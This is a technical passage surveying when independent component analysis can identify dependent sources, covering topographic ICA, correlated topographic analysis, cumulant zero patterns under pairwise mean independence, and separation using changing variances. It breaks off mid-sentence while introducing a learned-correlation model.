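For the ring with one neighbour on each side, recovering the order is straightforward if the sources are already known up to order and sign. We can compute the covariances of their energies, which, by the earlier argument, grow with the number of shared hidden variables. Linking each source to the two others with which it has the largest covariances reconstructs the ring, up to the 12 equivalent orders.

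Ribot and colleagues include topographic ICA in a class of models whose mixing matrix A is generically identifiable, but only up to relabelling of the sources, so their theorem does not establish the order. Their criterion for fourth-order cumulants also requires every source to have a different kurtosis, so it does not cover a ring with equal densities, where all the kurtoses are the same. Hyvärinen and colleagues support their method with simulations, and there seems to be no published proof that the topographic model determines both the columns of A and their layout.

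Such a proof would also not solve the estimation problem, because the algorithm maximises a lower bound and can stop at a local maximum where correctly estimated sources are in the wrong positions.

### A map appears whatever the data are like

The algorithm always returns a layout, because the user fixes h in advance. If the sources are independent, every order describes them equally well, but the algorithm still returns one. If their dependence is tree-shaped, the algorithm still fits it onto a ring or a grid. Hyvärinen and colleagues chose a two-dimensional grid for photographs because it is easy to display, and they leave open how many dimensions the structure of natural images has.

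In the photographs, energy covariances fell as distance on the grid increased, as the model predicts, but levelled off before reaching zero. This only partly confirms the model, because the algorithm had chosen the filters so that neighbours would be active together. The choice matters for images because they appear to have more good filters than one basis can hold. Ordinary ICA returns an arbitrary subset of them, while topographic ICA returns a subset that can be arranged on the grid. A stronger test would compare the grid's fit with that of other layouts on photographs not used for training.

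The obvious remedy would be to learn h from the data, which the 2001 paper mentions as future work. This is harder than learning the filters because the normalising constant depends on h, just as it depends on the pooling weights in Köster and Hyvärinen's model.

### Letting neighbours correlate

Topographic ICA uses only energy correlations, so it can miss an order that shows up in ordinary linear correlations. Sasaki, Gutmann and colleagues (2013), in *Correlated topographic analysis*, allow both. Their sources are again s_i = σ_i z_i, but neighbouring z_i are now correlated Gaussian variables. With unit variance for the z_i, this gives

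cov(s_i, s_j) = E(σ_i σ_j) cov(z_i, z_j)

cov(s_i², s_j²) = cov(σ_i², σ_j²) + 2 E(σ_i² σ_j²) cov(z_i, z_j)²

Linear correlation thus adds to the energy correlation. ICA could absorb the correlation between the two mixed coin flips discussed earlier into the mixing matrix. Here, however, the random scales multiply the z_i after they have become correlated, so the sources are generally not a linear mixture of independent ones.

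The exact likelihood is again intractable. After two approximations similar to the one in topographic ICA, and with all the free parameters fixed, the density on a ring becomes

log p(s) = −Σ_i (|s_i| + |s_i − s_{i+1}|) + constant

The first term favours sparse sources, as in ordinary ICA. The second favours neighbours with similar signed values. The second term is zero if two neighbours have the values 1 and 1, and −2 if they have the values 1 and −1. A function of their squares has the same value in both cases. Correlated topographic analysis therefore recovers the relative signs as well as the order, although all the signs can still be flipped together. On a ring of six sources, this reduces the number of equivalent answers from 768 to 24.

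The density assumes that neighbouring sources are positively correlated. Flipping the sign of one source makes a negative correlation positive, so negative correlations are usually not a problem. But on a ring with an odd number of negative correlations, no choice of signs makes every correlation positive.

Sasaki and colleagues found that gradient ascent from a random start put the sources in an almost random order. Starting from the true answer led to a higher likelihood, so the first result was only a local maximum. Rearranging the sources afterwards did not help, because the algorithm had already adjusted each one to correlate with the wrong neighbours. They instead run ordinary ICA first, then choose the order and signs that best fit the neighbour term, and then optimise everything together. The second step resembles the travelling salesman problem, with sources in place of cities. They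 use a dynamic programming procedure that keeps only one partial order for each possible last source, which makes it fast but means it can miss the best order.

The methods were compared on 20 sources with 30,000 samples, and each test was repeated 100 times. To make the comparison fairer, topographic ICA was given the same kind of ordering step.

| What neighbours share | Topographic ICA finds the order | Correlated topographic analysis finds the order | Separation by correlated topographic analysis, compared with the other methods |
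|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No order to find | No order to find | Worse |
| Energy correlation | Yes | Yes | Worse |
| Linear correlation | No | Yes | Similar or better |
| Both | Yes | Yes | Similar or better |

The gain in the third row comes with worse results in the first two. When the true sources are uncorrelated, the fixed density still pulls neighbours towards each other, so the estimated sources become mixtures. This is a serious drawback for a user who mainly wants the individual directions.

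On photographs, correlated topographic analysis gave a map much like that of topographic ICA, but most of its filters were edges instead of bars. The phases of neighbouring filters were also related, whereas in topographic ICA they show no clear relation.

Sasaki and colleagues also analysed the outputs of 144 simulated complex cells that responded to photographs. The map contained long contours, features that respond to the ends of lines, and star-like patterns, each in its own region. When they replaced the photographs with Gaussian noise of the same covariance, only the star-like patterns remained, so the contours and their arrangement reflect the structure of real images. Topographic ICA produced shorter contours and a more scattered map, but it had to be run without the special ordering step, so part of the difference may come from the optimiser.

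In their last example, they recorded which of 1,000 common context words occurred near each of 200,000 words in Wikipedia articles, and arranged 60 sources on a ring. The sources for units of time, quantities and Roman numerals became neighbours, as did those for job titles and personal names. By a dictionary-based measure, words in adjacent sources were more alike than random pairs of words. Their method's advantage over topographic ICA was small, and was statistically significant in the best of nine runs (p = 0.045) but not in the worst (p = 0.16).

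### Learning who the neighbours are

Some of the same researchers later dropped the fixed layout. *Simultaneous Estimation of Non-Gaussian Components and their Correlation Structure* uses the density

log p(s) = −Σ_i m_ii |s_i| − Σ_{i<j} m_ij |s_i − s_j| + constant

and learns the non-negative weights m_ij along with the filters. Correlated topographic analysis on a ring is the case in which m_ii and the weights between adjacent sources are 1 and all the others are 0. Score matching, which does not need the normalising constant, makes the weights easy to compute once the filters are fixed. Learning the two together is harder. Without an extra constraint, some weights grew so large that two filters became almost identical, so the method requires each m_ii to be at least as large as the sum of the other weights in its row.

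The benefit of learning the weights was clearest for sources with no order. In 100 artificial datasets, each with ten independent sources and 20,000 samples, correlated topographic analysis produced neighbours that were correlated both linearly and in energy, and separated the sources much less accurately than ICA. The method with learned weights found almost no links and did about as well as ICA. When three of the ten sources depended on each other, the method with learned weights recovered the group and separated the sources better than either of the other two. As with the fixed layouts, the evidence that learning the weights helps to identify the sources comes from simulations, not a theorem.

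When applied to spectrograms of speech, the method set most of the weights between different sources to zero. The largest weights connected features with similar peak frequencies. In an earlier map of such data, made with topographic ICA, neighbouring features often peaked at different frequencies. The learned weights form a network instead of a grid. Drawing this network on a page is a separate step, so the layout no longer influences the sources.

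## When can single sources still be identified although they are dependent?

If the sources are fully independent, every off-diagonal entry of every cumulant tensor is zero. Far fewer zeros should be enough to fix the n(n−1)/2 angles that whitening leaves unknown. Mesters and Zwiernik therefore asked which zeros in a single cumulant tensor force the remaining rotation to be a signed permutation. Their answers cover many kinds of dependent sources and don't require the sources to be divided into groups or arranged in a layout.

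Suppose the sources s are uncorrelated with unit variance, and we know that certain entries of their order-d cumulant tensor are zero. Any other candidate for the sources has the form y = Qs, where Q is a rotation or reflection. We can't rule out y if its order-d cumulant tensor has zeros in the same places.

Take two sources at order 3, with κ_112 = κ_122 = 0. A rotation gives y_1 = as_1 − bs_2 and y_2 = bs_1 + as_2, where a and b are the cosine and sine of the angle. Then

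E(y_1² y_2) = ab(aκ_111 + bκ_222)

E(y_1 y_2²) = ab(bκ_111 − aκ_222)

The squares of the two brackets add up to κ_111² + κ_222². So if either source is skewed, both averages can vanish only when ab = 0, which leaves just the signed permutations.

### Two patterns of zeros

Mesters and Zwiernik extend this to any number of sources and any order of 3 or higher. If the tensor is diagonal and at most one of its diagonal entries is zero, the data determine A up to the order and signs of the sources. This assumes much less than independence, because the sources may depend on each other in any way that leaves the tensor diagonal.

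Diagonal cumulant tensors don't suit symmetric sources with correlated energies. The third-order cumulants of these sources are all zero, so they can't help identify the sources, and the fourth-order tensor isn't diagonal because the entries κ_iijj are nonzero. For these sources, Mesters and Zwiernik use a weaker pattern they call reflectionally invariant, in which an entry may be nonzero only if each index appears an even number of times. At order 4, this allows nonzero κ_iiii and κ_iijj but requires κ_iiij, κ_iijk and κ_ijkl to be zero.

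With this pattern, the fourth-order tensor determines A if the sums Σ_i κ_iijj are different for every source j. Mesters and Zwiernik prove this by induction over the order, but at order 4 there is a shorter argument. Consider the matrix

M = E(|s|² ssᵀ)

which is a covariance matrix that gives more weight to long vectors. The pattern makes M diagonal. A rotation leaves |s| unchanged and turns M into QMQᵀ, so the source directions are eigenvectors of the same matrix computed from the whitened data. If the diagonal entries of M are all different, it has no other eigenvectors. These entries equal the sums in the condition, apart from a constant.

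Both results apply to sources of the form s_i = σ_i z_i, where the z_i are independent of each other and of the scales. At order 3,

E(s_i s_j s_k) = E(σ_i σ_j σ_k) E(z_i z_j z_k)

which is zero unless i = j = k. The third-order tensor is therefore diagonal however strongly the scales depend on each other, and A is identifiable if at most one source has zero skewness.

If the z_i are symmetric, we need order 4. With one scale σ shared by all n sources, the diagonal entries of M are E(σ⁴)(E(z_j⁴) + n − 1), which differ exactly when the kurtoses of the z_j differ. In the earlier example, where σ² is 0.5 or 1.5, a Gaussian z_1 and a coin flip z_2 give entries of 5 and 2.5, so the axes are identifiable. Two Gaussians give 5 and 5, because that pair is spherical. Two coin flips give 2.5 and 2.5, so the condition fails for them too, even though their scatter plot, the corners of two squares, has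 obvious directions.

### Pairwise mean independence

Ribot and colleagues showed that even fewer zeros are enough. They assume only pairwise mean independence, the earlier condition that no source shifts the mean of another:

E(s_i | s_j) = E(s_i) for all i ≠ j

This condition is weaker than the mean independence that Mesters and Zwiernik use, in which knowing *all* the other sources together leaves the average of s_i unchanged. The earlier example of three coin flips with s_3 = s_1s_2 satisfies the weaker condition but not mean independence.

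Each condition gives one zero at every order. If we average over s_i first while holding s_j fixed, then

E(s_i s_j^(d−1)) = E(s_j^(d−1) E(s_i | s_j)) = 0

and the corresponding cumulant, κ_ij…j, is also zero. Conversely, if all these cumulants vanish at every order and the generating function is finite near zero, the sources are pairwise mean independent.

For five sources at order 4, the tensor has 70 distinct entries, and whitening leaves ten angles unknown. The assumptions differ greatly in how many zeros they impose:

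| Assumption | Entries that must be zero | Free entries |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | 65 | 5 |
| Mean independence | 55 | 15 |
| Pairwise mean independence | 20 | 50 |

Ribot and colleagues prove that the 20 zeros are enough for generic sources. Mesters and Zwiernik had stated the underlying algebraic result as a conjecture and proved it only for two sources.

### Source directions as eigenvectors

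The proof reinterprets the zeros in terms of eigenvectors of the cumulant tensor. For a unit vector v, the cumulants of each observation x_i with d − 1 copies of the projection v·x form a vector. If this vector is a multiple of v, then v is an eigenvector of the tensor. At order 2, this is the usual definition of an eigenvector of the covariance matrix.

Let v be the axis of source j. Contracting the tensor with v along all but one index gives a vector with entries κ_1j…j, κ_2j…j and so on, so v is an eigenvector exactly when κ_ij…j = 0 for every i ≠ j. Pairwise mean independence therefore makes the source axes an orthogonal basis of eigenvectors. Rotating the tensor also rotates its eigenvectors, so the sources are identifiable if the tensor has only one such basis, up to order and signs.

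Ribot, Seigal and Zwiernik (2025), in *Orthogonal eigenvectors and singular vectors of tensors*, proved that a generic tensor with an orthogonal basis of eigenvectors has only one such basis. For two sources, they prove this by counting dimensions. Requiring a second basis at a given angle to the first imposes two further linear conditions on the tensor, while varying the angle adds one free parameter, so the tensors with a second basis form a set of lower dimension. At orders 4 and 6, an angle of 45 degrees imposes only one condition, but the angle is then fixed, so these tensors also form a set of lower dimension.

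For more sources, the paper splits a rotation into separate rotations in perpendicular planes. This step seems incomplete, because the change of axes that splits the rotation also moves the zeros. The theorem still holds, and it can also be derived from a calculation in the later paper by Ribot and colleagues. They list all the eigenvectors of a diagonal tensor. Each mixes a subset of the sources, and for generic diagonal entries, eigenvectors with overlapping subsets are not orthogonal. An orthogonal basis of n eigenvectors for n sources therefore needs n non-overlapping subsets, so each subset contains a single source. Such a tensor has finitely many eigenvectors and no second orthogonal basis. Whether a second basis exists depends on polynomial equations, so almost every tensor with the same zeros lacks one too.

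### Dropping one condition

Ribot and colleagues also prove that pairwise mean independence is, in one sense, the weakest assumption that makes A identifiable. If it holds for every ordered pair of sources except one, a generic cumulant tensor no longer determines A.

Mesters and Zwiernik give an example with two sources at order 3. The cumulants are κ_111 = 1, κ_222 = 2, κ_112 = 3 and κ_122 = 0, but we know only that the last is zero. The second axis must then be an eigenvector of the cumulant tensor, while the first need only be perpendicular to it. The tensor has three eigenvectors, (0, 1), (4, 3)/5 and (1, −1)/√2, and any of them can serve as the second axis. Choosing a sign for each axis gives 12 possible matrices, of which only four are correct.

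The remaining ambiguity is finite, unlike the free angles in a spherical block. In general, one zero for each pair of sources is enough to leave only finitely many rotations under mild conditions. Checking identifiability by making small changes to A can therefore be misleading, because it can show that no nearby matrix fits equally well but misses wrong answers that are far away.

The result concerns one tensor at a time. In the example, if s_1 is mean independent of s_2, then (0, 1) is an eigenvector at every order. The false candidates generally change from one order to the next, so comparing two orders would usually rule them out. Some sources can be identified even though they violate the assumption. In the earlier parabola pair, s_2 = (s_1² − 1)/√2, so the mean of s_2 depends on s_1. But at order 4 the tensor still has both required zeros, and Ribot and colleagues show that it determines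 the axes.

### Two sources at order 4

"Generic" sources exclude some important cases, and with two sources we can find all of them. Rotating the pair gives

κ′_1112 = ab[a²κ_1111 − b²κ_2222 − 3(a² − b²)κ_1122]

κ′_1222 = ab[b²κ_1111 − a²κ_2222 + 3(a² − b²)κ_1122]

A competing answer exists only if both brackets are zero. Their sum is κ_1111 − κ_2222, so there is no competing answer if the two sources have different kurtoses.

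If both kurtoses equal κ, the brackets reduce to (a² − b²)(κ − 3κ_1122) and its negative. There are two ways to make them zero:

- If a² = b², the rotation is by 45 degrees, and it fits whatever the value of κ_1122.
- If κ_1122 = κ/3, every rotation fits.

Spherical pairs always have the second property. The pair on a circle has cumulants of −1.5 and −0.5, and two Gaussians with the earlier shared scale have 0.75 and 0.25. Two coin flips with that scale have −1.75 and 0.25, so the 45-degree rotation is the only alternative to the true sources.

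This ambiguity is a drawback of relaxing independence. Two independent uniform sources fill a square, and ordinary ICA can find the directions of its sides. But if we turn the square by 45 degrees, its coordinates are still pairwise mean independent. Someone who assumes only pairwise mean independence can't tell which pair of coordinates is the original sources.

### Checks for more sources

Ribot and colleagues state that, for any number of pairwise mean independent sources, the order-3 tensor determines the axes if and only if at most one of its diagonal entries is zero, and the order-4 tensor determines them if and only if its diagonal entries are all different. For two sources, these are the conditions derived above.

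With three or more sources, however, the checks have exceptions. Let e_1, e_2 and e_3 be independent exponential variables with their means subtracted. Let c_1 and c_2 be independent coin flips and c_3 = −c_1c_2, and define

s_i = (e_i + c_i)/√2

These sources are pairwise independent, and all of them are skewed, so they pass the order-3 check. Their third-order tensor corresponds to a multiple of the polynomial

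x_1³ + x_2³ + x_3³ − 3x_1x_2x_3

This polynomial doesn't change under rotation about the line through (1, 1, 1). Rotating the three axes about that line therefore gives infinitely many other bases of eigenvectors, such as (−1, 2, 2)/3, (2, −1, 2)/3 and (2, 2, −1)/3. The problem comes from κ_123, which pairwise mean independence does not constrain. Full mean independence would make κ_123 zero, so the result for diagonal tensors would apply.

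At order 4, three sources with different kurtoses can also have a second basis, but only if their cross-cumulants are finely balanced. Such exceptions don't contradict the generic theorem, but because of them, passing a check on the diagonal entries doesn't prove that the sources are identifiable. The condition on the sums Σ_i κ_iijj is safer if full mean independence is plausible.

Even the two-source conditions become complicated from order 5. Ribot and colleagues computed them up to order 9, where the condition is a polynomial with 752 terms. The general case remains open.

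### Identical sources on a ring

Sources in topographic ICA are pairwise mean independent, because their signs come from the z_i, which are independent of everything else. Suppose the sources lie on a ring, the neighbourhood function has equal weights, the z_i are identically distributed, and so are the hidden variables.

If the z_i are skewed, the third-order tensor is enough to identify the sources, because all its diagonal entries are nonzero and all the others are zero. If the z_i are symmetric, all the sources have the same kurtosis, and we can replace any two of them, s_i and s_j, with (s_i + s_j)/√2 and (s_i − s_j)/√2 while keeping the zero entries of the fourth-order tensor at zero.

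Checking for the same zeros at higher orders doesn't rule out this false answer. A reflection of the ring swaps s_i and s_j, so their joint distribution stays the same when we swap them or flip their signs. Knowing their sum therefore doesn't change the mean of their difference, and vice versa. The false sources are thus also pairwise mean independent, and their tensors have the required zeros at every order.

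Higher orders can help if two sources have equal kurtoses but different distributions. At order 6, the 45-degree rotation fits two symmetric sources only if

κ_111111 + 5κ_111122 = 5κ_112222 + κ_222222

Identical sources always satisfy this equation, but others usually don't.

For identical symmetric sources, we have to use the sizes of the cumulants as well as the zeros. This works well when the z_i are Gaussian, as in the usual version of topographic ICA. Take any combination of the sources with weights q_i whose squares add up to 1. For given scales it is Gaussian with variance Σ q_i²σ_i², so its kurtosis is

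3 var(Σ q_i² σ_i²)

The kurtosis of a mixture is 3 times an average of the covariances between the σ_i². No covariance can exceed the common variance of the σ_i², so no mixture has a higher kurtosis than the sources themselves. A mixture can match their kurtosis only if the scales involved are identical.

In the earlier ring of six, with exponential hidden variables, each source has a kurtosis of 1. A 45-degree mixture of two sources has a kurtosis of 0.83 if they are adjacent, 0.67 if they are two steps apart and 0.5 if they are opposite. The directions with the highest kurtosis are therefore the sources. Once we know them, their energy covariances give the order around the ring, as described earlier. So this model is identifiable, but the argument relies on the Gaussian z_i and the equal distributions of the scales as well as the pattern of zeros.

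### Axes inside an irreducible block

Mesters and Zwiernik recover each source individually when the sources share a scale, provided the z_i have different kurtoses. Results like this may seem to conflict with the subspace theorems, because sources with a shared scale often form one irreducible block, however many there are, and Theis's theorem determines the sources within a block only up to an invertible matrix.

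An irreducible block has no basis that splits it into *independent* parts, but it may still have one in which the sources are mean independent. Theis's theorem can't single out that basis because it assumes nothing about the structure within a block.

The following pairs are all irreducible:

| Pair | Does a zero pattern at order 4 fix the axes? |
|---|---|
| Point on a circle | No, every rotation fits |
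| Shared scale, two Gaussian z_i | No, every rotation fits |
| Shared scale, two coin flips | Not quite, a 45-degree rotation also fits |
| Shared scale, one Gaussian z_i and one coin flip | Yes |
| Parabola | Yes |

If a hundred sources share a scale and the z_i have different kurtoses, mean independence determines all 4,950 angles that the subspace theorem leaves free. But the analyst has to justify assuming mean independence, because the irreducibility of a block is not evidence for or against it.

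### Why ordinary ICA can miss the true answer

Many ICA methods still assume that the tensor is diagonal. At order 4, one such method maximises the sum of the squared diagonal entries. This is equivalent to minimising the sum of the squared off-diagonal entries, since a rotation doesn't change the sum of all the squared entries.

Under pairwise mean independence, the true axes are always a stationary point of this objective. Turning source i towards source j by a small angle ε changes κ_iiii by about 4εκ_iiij, and κ_iiij is zero, so there is no first-order change. However, this stationary point may be a minimum, or a local maximum with a higher maximum elsewhere.

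Two coin flips with a shared scale show all three possibilities. Let m = E(σ⁴), which is 1 for a constant scale and grows as the scale fluctuates more. At an angle with cosine a and sine b, both outputs have the kurtosis

m − 3 + 4ma²b²

This is m − 3 at the true axes and 2m − 3 at 45 degrees.

| m | Kurtosis at the true axes | Kurtosis at 45 degrees | The true axes are |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | −1.75 | −0.5 | the global maximum |
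| 2.5 | −0.5 | 2 | a local maximum |
| 4 | 1 | 5 | a minimum |

Ribot and colleagues describe the true axes as local maxima for two sources, but the last row shows that they aren't always. With m = 4, a perfect optimiser would move away from the true axes even if it started next to them.

### Simulations

Mesters and Zwiernik simulated two sources with a shared exponential scale in 1,000 datasets of 200 samples each. They measured the Amari error, which here runs from 0 for a perfect answer to 1 for a rotation by 45 degrees. Picking an angle at random would give an average error of about 0.44.

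When the z_i had two well-separated peaks, FastICA scored 0.66 and JADE 0.67, both worse than chance. The sources have a kurtosis of about 5.3, but the 45-degree mixtures have about 10.1, so an ICA method that looks for large kurtosis selects the mixtures instead of the sources. The method based on the reflectionally invariant pattern scored 0.18. Topographic ICA's score varied even more with the distribution, from 0.05 for sharply peaked z_i to 0.91 for those with two well-separated peaks.

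These simulations are weaker evidence for the identifiability theorem because both z_i had the same distribution in every test, the case the fourth-order condition excludes. With Gaussian z_i, the sources were also spherical, so no method could recover them from the data. The ICA methods scored about 0.44 or slightly more, as expected, but the fourth-order method scored 0.29. Something other than the data must have helped it, perhaps the optimiser's starting point.

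Ribot and colleagues chose sources with different kurtoses. They mixed an independent pair, with weight 1 − α, and a dependent but pairwise mean independent pair, with weight α. They drew a million samples for each test and took the median of 100 repetitions. Their method, which uses gradient descent to make only the entries κ_ijjj small, recovered the sources for every α. FastICA, JADE and a gradient method that makes the whole tensor diagonal failed for α ≥ 0.6.

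At α = 1, the kurtoses are −0.14 and −1.41, and κ_1122 is −0.52. The sum of the squared kurtoses is 2.02 for the true axes and 2.76 for the axes rotated by 45 degrees, so maximising the ICA objective again gives the wrong axes. By the same calculation, the two sums should be equal at about α = 0.71. The reported failures begin at a somewhat smaller α, which the objective alone doesn't explain, but ICA still identified the sources when the dependence was mild.

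The new method becomes slow as the number of sources grows. With 25 random starts, it failed for five or more sources. It needed on the order of 10^(n−2) starts for n sources, or about 1,000 for five sources and 100 million for ten. The theorem guarantees that the right answer is unique, but not that a search will find it. With enough starts, the method's error fell in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of samples.

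When the sources are fully mean independent, the matrix M makes the search unnecessary, since standard methods can compute its eigenvectors even for thousands of variables. But with many sources, some of its eigenvalues are likely to be close together, and sampling noise then mixes the corresponding eigenvectors.

### A brain recording

Ribot and colleagues also applied their method to the scalp recording described earlier, whose five components keep 93% of the variance of the 64 electrodes. They measured violations of pairwise mean independence, like those of independence, as a fraction of the fourth-order tensor's total size. Each figure for the three methods with random starts is the best of 50 runs.

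| Method | Violation of pairwise mean independence | Violation of independence |
|---|---|---|
| Whitening only | 0.50 | 0.97 |
| Method for pairwise mean independence | 0.09 | 0.56 |
| ICA by gradient descent | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| FastICA | 0.41 | 0.69 |
| JADE | 0.34 | 0.54 |

Pairwise mean independence fits this recording much better than independence does, partly because it requires fewer tensor entries to be zero. Of the 625 entries in the full tensor, independence requires 620 to be zero, and pairwise mean independence only 80. If all the entries were equally large, the violation would be 0.996 for independence and 0.36 for pairwise mean independence. The actual violation of pairwise mean independence is 0.09, still well below 0.36, although the method also chose ten angles to make it small.

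The gradient version of ICA appears to do almost as well in one run, with 0.10, but a user would have picked the run with the best value of the ICA objective, which violated pairwise mean independence by 0.18. We would expect this if the ICA objective has a stationary point near the pairwise mean independent answer and a better optimum elsewhere.

The new method also isolated the signal from eye blinks, a common test for ICA on such data. The other four components can't be checked against known sources, so the better fit doesn't prove that they correspond to separate sources in the brain.

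## What do explicit models of changing variance add?

Cumulant conditions such as pairwise mean independence do not depend on the order of the samples. But in many recordings the scales σ_i change slowly, so a voice that is loud now will probably still be loud a few milliseconds later. This persistence can help to separate sources.

### Energies a moment apart

*Blind separation of sources that have spatiotemporal variance dependencies* (Hyvärinen and Hurri, 2004) introduced double-blind separation, which does not assume particular source distributions or a particular form of dependence between the sources. The sources again have the form s_i = σ_i z_i, but the scale σ_i, now called the activity level, changes over time. The z_i are also independent of their own past, and the activity levels may depend on each other in any way.

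The method whitens the data and looks for the rotation whose outputs y_i maximise

J = Σ_ij [cov(y_i(t)², y_j(t−Δ)²)]²

where Δ is a fixed delay. According to Kawanabe and Müller (2005), in *Estimating Functions for Blind Separation When Sources Have Variance Dependencies*, Hyvärinen and Hurri proved that the true sources maximise J if the matrix K, with entries K_ij = cov(s_i(t)², s_j(t−Δ)²), has full rank.

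The values of the z_i at two different times are independent, so they drop out of the delayed covariance K_ij, which equals cov(σ_i(t)², σ_j(t−Δ)²). The z_i can therefore even be Gaussian. If q_ik is the weight of source k in output i, the delayed energy covariances of the outputs form the matrix PKPᵀ, where P has the entries q_ik². Each row and column of P adds up to 1, so mixing the sources replaces the entries of K with weighted averages, which can't increase the sum of their squares.

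For example, suppose K has the rows (0.4, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.4). The true sources give J = 0.40. After a 45-degree rotation, all four covariances are 0.3 and J = 0.36. But if two sources have identical activity levels, all four entries of K are equal, and every rotation gives the same J. If the activity levels are independent over time, K is zero and J contains no information.

Full rank is sufficient but not necessary. If K has rows (0.4, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.1), it is singular because both energies follow the same time course with different strengths. J still falls from 0.25 to about 0.20 at 45 degrees, and only the true sources maximise it.

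### Ordinary ICA on the same sources

In Hyvärinen and Hurri's simulations, ordinary ICA failed where their method worked. Kawanabe and Müller repeated the test with five sources and 10,000 samples, then tried other levels and other z_i. The table gives the median Amari index over 100 runs. For five sources, the index ranges from 0 (perfect) to 40. The "fourth roots" are signed fourth roots of uniform variables, and their distribution has two peaks. The Laplace distribution has one sharp peak and heavy tails.

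| Activity levels | z_i | Double-blind method | FastICA (tanh) | JADE | Cubic quasi-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, with memory | Fourth roots | 0.52 | 9.25 | 10.79 | 11.32 |
| Random, with memory | Uniform | 0.70 | 0.38 | 0.66 | 27.77 |
| Sine waves of different frequencies | Laplace | 0.79 | 0.23 | 0.43 | 29.97 |
| The same sine wave for all | Laplace | 6.45 | 0.48 | 0.84 | 28.37 |
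| The same sine wave for all | Fourth roots | 22.05 | 27.04 | 26.49 | 0.14 |
| Random, no memory | Laplace | 7.63 | 0.44 | 1.24 | 28.43 |

The first row is the original test. Its sources look almost Gaussian because the fluctuating levels raise the kurtosis about as much as the two-peaked z_i lower it. With uniform z_i, these effects no longer cancel, and FastICA does better than the double-blind method. The double-blind method does badly in the last three rows, where K is singular or zero.

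To explain why ordinary ICA can work at all, Kawanabe and Müller use estimating functions. An estimating function depends on the data and on a candidate matrix, and its average is zero at the true matrix whatever the distributions of the z_i and the levels. Quasi-likelihood methods, which assume a possibly wrong density for each source, look for outputs with

E(φ(y_i) y_j) = 0 for all i ≠ j

where φ comes from the assumed density and is typically tanh or a cube. The true sources satisfy this equation. Once we fix the levels, φ(σ_i z_i) and σ_j z_j are independent, and the second has mean zero. (Pairwise mean independence would be enough for this step.)

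The true solution must also be isolated. If we scale the sources so that E(φ(s_i) s_i) = 1, this requires

E(φ′(s_i) s_j²) E(φ′(s_j) s_i²) ≠ 1 for every pair

along with some finite moments. For a cubic φ and two sources with the same kurtosis κ, the condition reduces to κ ≠ 3κ_1122, which spherical pairs violate.

FastICA and JADE satisfy similar equations, though JADE does so only in the limit of many samples. A method by Pham and Cardoso that uses slowly changing variances does too, but it can't separate sources whose variances stay proportional. SOBI can't separate the sources in this model because it relies on correlations between a source and its own past, which these sources don't have.

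### Why a consistent method can still fail

These results are local. They guarantee a solution near the true matrix given enough data, but the equations can have other solutions, and one of those may score better on the ICA objective.

In the fifth row of the table, for example, the sources have a kurtosis of about −0.9, but an equal mixture of all five has about +1.9. A method that maximizes the size of the kurtosis, whatever its sign, therefore scores mixtures above the true sources, even though the true sources also solve its equations. When Kawanabe and Müller started the cubic version of FastICA at the true matrix, with 50,000 samples, it gave a valid answer in all 100 runs. They attribute the earlier failures to limited data and local optima. With this version of FastICA, though, mixtures would still score higher if there were more data.

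Cubic quasi-likelihood selects sources with *small* fourth moments, so it recovers the true sources in the fifth row, where they are its optimum, but fails on the Laplace sources. JADE's objective also favours the true sources in the fifth row, but a calculation from the exact cumulants shows that the effect is over twenty times weaker than if the levels were constant. This fits with JADE needing 200,000 samples to succeed in 92 of 100 runs.

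Real speech was easier to separate. Kawanabe and Müller mixed two recordings of people counting, one in English and one in Spanish, after inserting pauses that raised the correlation between their activity levels to 0.65. In a second test, they stretched and shortened the syllables of a Japanese recording until the correlation between its activity levels and those of another recording was 0.74. The median errors of FastICA and JADE were at most 0.19 on a scale from 0 to 4. SOBI also separated the speech well, which means that speech has correlations over time that the model leaves out.

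The full likelihood of the variance model is not necessarily a better choice than an ICA objective that ignores the levels. Kawanabe showed in *New algorithms for blind separation when sources have spatial variance dependencies* (2004) that the likelihood estimator is generally inconsistent if the assumed densities or dependences are wrong. The likelihood equation multiplies y_j by a function of the estimated level of source i, and that estimate depends on all the outputs, including y_j. The average of this product need not be zero, for example if the sources are skewed.

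Kawanabe's remedy is to estimate each source's level from a running average of that source's energies alone. In simulations this did about as well as FastICA or slightly better, but it still failed on Hyvärinen and Hurri's original data. When only the mixing matrix is needed, it is safer to leave the links between levels out of the equations than to model them wrongly.

### Equations between energies

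Some users want to know the links themselves. Hirayama and Hyvärinen, in *Structural equations and divisive normalization for energy-dependent component analysis* (2011), describe them with structural equations, which express each variable in terms of the others and a disturbance of its own. With L_i = ln|s_i|, the equations are

L_i = Σ_j h_ij L_j + h_i0 + r_i

where the disturbances r_i are independent. Solving for r_i and taking exponentials gives

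exp(r_i) = |s_i| / (exp(h_i0) Π_j |s_j|^h_ij)

This is a form of divisive normalisation, an operation in standard models of visual cortex that divides each cell's response by the activity of other cells. The usual version divides by a weighted sum of energies, whereas this one divides by a product. For example, if L_2 = 0.5L_1 + r_2, dividing |s_2| by √|s_1| gives a quantity that is independent of s_1. When |s_1| = 4 and |s_2| = 3, that quantity is 3/√4 = 1.5.

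Hirayama and Hyvärinen avoid the intractable integral of topographic ICA by making every z_i a fair coin flip, so that σ_i is simply |s_i|. The density is then exact:

p(s) = 2^(−n) |det(I − H)| Π_i ρ(r_i)/|s_i|

where H contains the h_ij and ρ is the assumed density of the disturbances. Starting from FastICA's answer, gradient ascent fits the filters and H together.

Different matrices H can give the same distribution, so H needs a constraint. One option is to forbid loops of influence, which makes H identifiable if the disturbances are non-Gaussian. The other is to require H to be symmetric. I − H is then the inverse square root of the covariance matrix of the L_i, provided that the disturbances have unit variance and I − H is positive definite. Both arguments start from known sources, so they don't prove that A is identifiable.

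In simulations with ten sources in a chain, learning H improved the estimated filters, especially when the links were strong. The data were generated from the model itself, so the sources suited it. Without links, the sources' sizes varied by only about 10%, so each source switched at random between nearly fixed positive and negative values.

When the symmetric version was fitted to photographs, features with similar positions, orientations and frequencies had positive links, while phase made little difference. Normalisation therefore divides a feature's response mainly by the responses of similar features. Hirayama and Hyvärinen also applied the version without loops to magnetic brain recordings from one person who was presented with sounds, images and touches. It linked a group of sources in auditory areas, mostly in the left hemisphere, with influence running from front to back. Hirayama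 and Hyvärinen suggest that this may reflect top-down processing, but the directions depend on assuming that there are no loops.

### Learning correlations as well

Random signs rule out linear correlation between sources. The learned-weight model in *Simultaneous Estimation of Non-Gaussian Components and their Correlation Structure* allows it. The model draws a random precision matrix (the inverse of a covariance matrix) for each observation, then draws Gaussian sources with that precision:

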